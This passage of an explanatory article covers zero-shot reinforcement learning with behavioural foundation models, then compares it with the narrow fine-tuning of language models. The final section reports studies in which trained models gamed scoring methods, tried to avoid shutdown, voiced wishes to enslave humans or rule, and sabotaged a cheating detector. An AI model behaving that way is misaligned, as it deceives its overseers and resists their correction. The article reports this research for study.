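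The last sum does not depend on where the agent is or what it does. It combines all the information the method needs about the reward into one list of numbers, which the method uses as the code $z$. The policy then takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. During training, the program draws codes at random and learns a policy for each, so that it already has a policy when someone specifies a reward.

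*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) used this method for Meta Motivo, a policy for a simulated human body with 23 movable parts. A user can specify a goal by giving rewards for a sample of states, choosing a pose to reach, or supplying a recorded movement to imitate. In each case, a short calculation with $B$ gives the code. Random exploration would rarely get such an unstable body to do anything useful, so the team also trained the policies to resemble recordings of human movement. *BFM-Zero* (2025) uses the same three kinds of instruction to control a real humanoid robot with 29 joints.

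Researchers call these systems *behavioural foundation models*, and describe their response to a new reward as "zero-shot". *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that forward-backward policies in an earlier study by Touati and colleagues performed about 80% as well as agents trained for each task. However, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that "zero-shot" is misleading, because the program first needs examples labelled with the new task's reward. For a novel objective, the policy doesn't have to be retrained, but somebody still has to judge behaviour to provide those examples.

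### Finding the code from comparisons

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, replaced the reward labels with preference comparisons. They averaged $B$ over each clip to get a summary $b$, then looked for the code that makes the recorded choices most probable:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{e^{z\cdot b_1}}{e^{z\cdot b_1}+e^{z\cdot b_2}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a reward that must be a weighted sum of the features in $B$. The search adjusts at most a few hundred numbers, and because the loss is convex, it can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The usual approach, training a separate reward network and converting its scores into a code, did much worse than using the true rewards. The network's predictions had bunched in the middle of the range.

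Yang and colleagues tested the method on recordings of largely aimless exploration, with 2,000 comparisons from a simulated judge for each task. The table gives average scores over four tasks for each body. The last column shows the results when they also trained $F$, $B$ and the policy further for the chosen goal.

| Simulated body | Best earlier preference method | Search for a code only | Search and further training |
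|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point that moves to a corner | 338 | 69 | 571 |

The code search alone more than doubled the best earlier score on the walker but failed almost completely on the moving point. One reason may be that training uses randomly drawn codes, while the code that fits a person's choices can be quite different from most of them and so out of distribution. Further training fixes this by adapting the networks to the new goal, but the system is then no longer a fixed policy with a new input. The scores measure performance on the goal it was adapted to, so they don't show how well it would still respond to other codes.

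After further training, the four-legged robot performed only about 10% worse with 200 comparisons than with 2,000. Yang and colleagues also used existing sets of human judgements for three standard tasks with a simulated hand or arm. Their method clearly beat the better of two rival methods on one task, roughly matched it on another and did slightly worse on the third. The people who gave these judgements weren't trying to teach anything new.

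Another approach is to carry over what people preferred in earlier tasks. *PrefO2O* (2026) learns from 100 comparisons in each of three source tasks, then trains on a fourth without human answers. This can work when the new task rewards similar things. But without answers about the new task, the program can't discover that the person now wants something different, as they do when the goal is new.

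### Goals the features leave out

In the delivery game, no choice of weights can reward the agent for driving quietly, because the features count only coins and collisions. Learned features have the same limit, although it's harder to see. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that if the features can express a reward exactly, the system can in theory produce the best policy for it. Otherwise, the system uses the closest weighted sum of features it can find, and the agent pursues that instead.

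The closest sum can still miss the goal. If 99 states are worth 0 and one is worth 1, a reward of 0 everywhere has an average squared error of only 0.01, but it doesn't distinguish the goal from the other states. Tu and colleagues adjust the code to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states while staying close to the original fit. For a simulated four-legged robot in one maze, this raised the success rate of a forward-backward policy from 77.5% to 88.8%. In another maze the rate fell from 51.5% to 45.7%, but the average improved for all five kinds of features they tested. The method requires a reward for each state and can only make better use of the existing features.

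More features would help, and *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) discusses codes that aren't limited to weighted sums. It also points out that the framework assumes the user's reward is known exactly once training is over. Human comparisons never provide an exact reward. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* addresses part of this problem by letting the agent collect reward labels while it acts on a code that could still be the best one, given the labels so far.

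The recordings also limit what the agent can learn. Even after further training, the moving point in Yang and colleagues' experiment scored 6 when the goal was the bottom right corner and 927 when it was the top left. The exploration data rarely covered the bottom right, and the comparisons contained little information about it. Both the recordings and the features would limit teaching a backflip, since recordings of hopping may contain no flips and the features would have to distinguish a good rotation from a fall.

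### Narrow training of language models

Developers usually change a language model's behaviour by training it further, so its old and new goals can also mix. Brown and Young give this as the reason for their maze study. Current models are trained in several stages, first to predict text, then on human preferences, and then on tasks with checkable answers. Nobody can yet predict how these stages combine.

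*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2026) showed how far the effects of one narrow stage of training can spread. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user wasn't told about. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. In a control experiment, they kept the same code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the resulting model hardly ever gave misaligned answers. The spread therefore seems to have depended on what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions.

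Training on harmless tasks can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on more than 1,000 examples of small tasks, such as writing a poem, in which the answer exploited a weakness in the stated scoring method. The model then did the same in new tasks, tried to avoid being shut down, and described wanting to rule as a dictator. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) gives an example with no bad behaviour in the training data. Models trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if they were living in the 19th century.

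Those models learned by imitating written answers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which makes their experiment closer to the maze study. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and when asked to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Later training on human preferences in ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working on tasks as an agent. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

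The persistence resembles what happened in the mazes. In both cases, a later stage of training corrected the behaviour it covered, but an earlier tendency remained in situations it didn't cover. The training in both was also consistent with several broader goals or dispositions, and which one the system learned depended on more than the reward.

The comparison can't go much further on present evidence. Maze agents started from random weights and carried over preferences for colours and shapes that their trainers could list in advance. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text about people and their motives, so training it on insecure code can bring out a general pattern of malicious behaviour that the code doesn't contain. Brown and Young's equations need a list of ten features, and nobody has one that would describe such patterns. Brown and Young also fitted the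 equations only to maze agents, so the 20% and 12% figures neither confirm nor contradict their model. A closer test would train copies of one language model on the same two narrow tasks in opposite orders, then compare their behaviour on tasks that neither stage covered.
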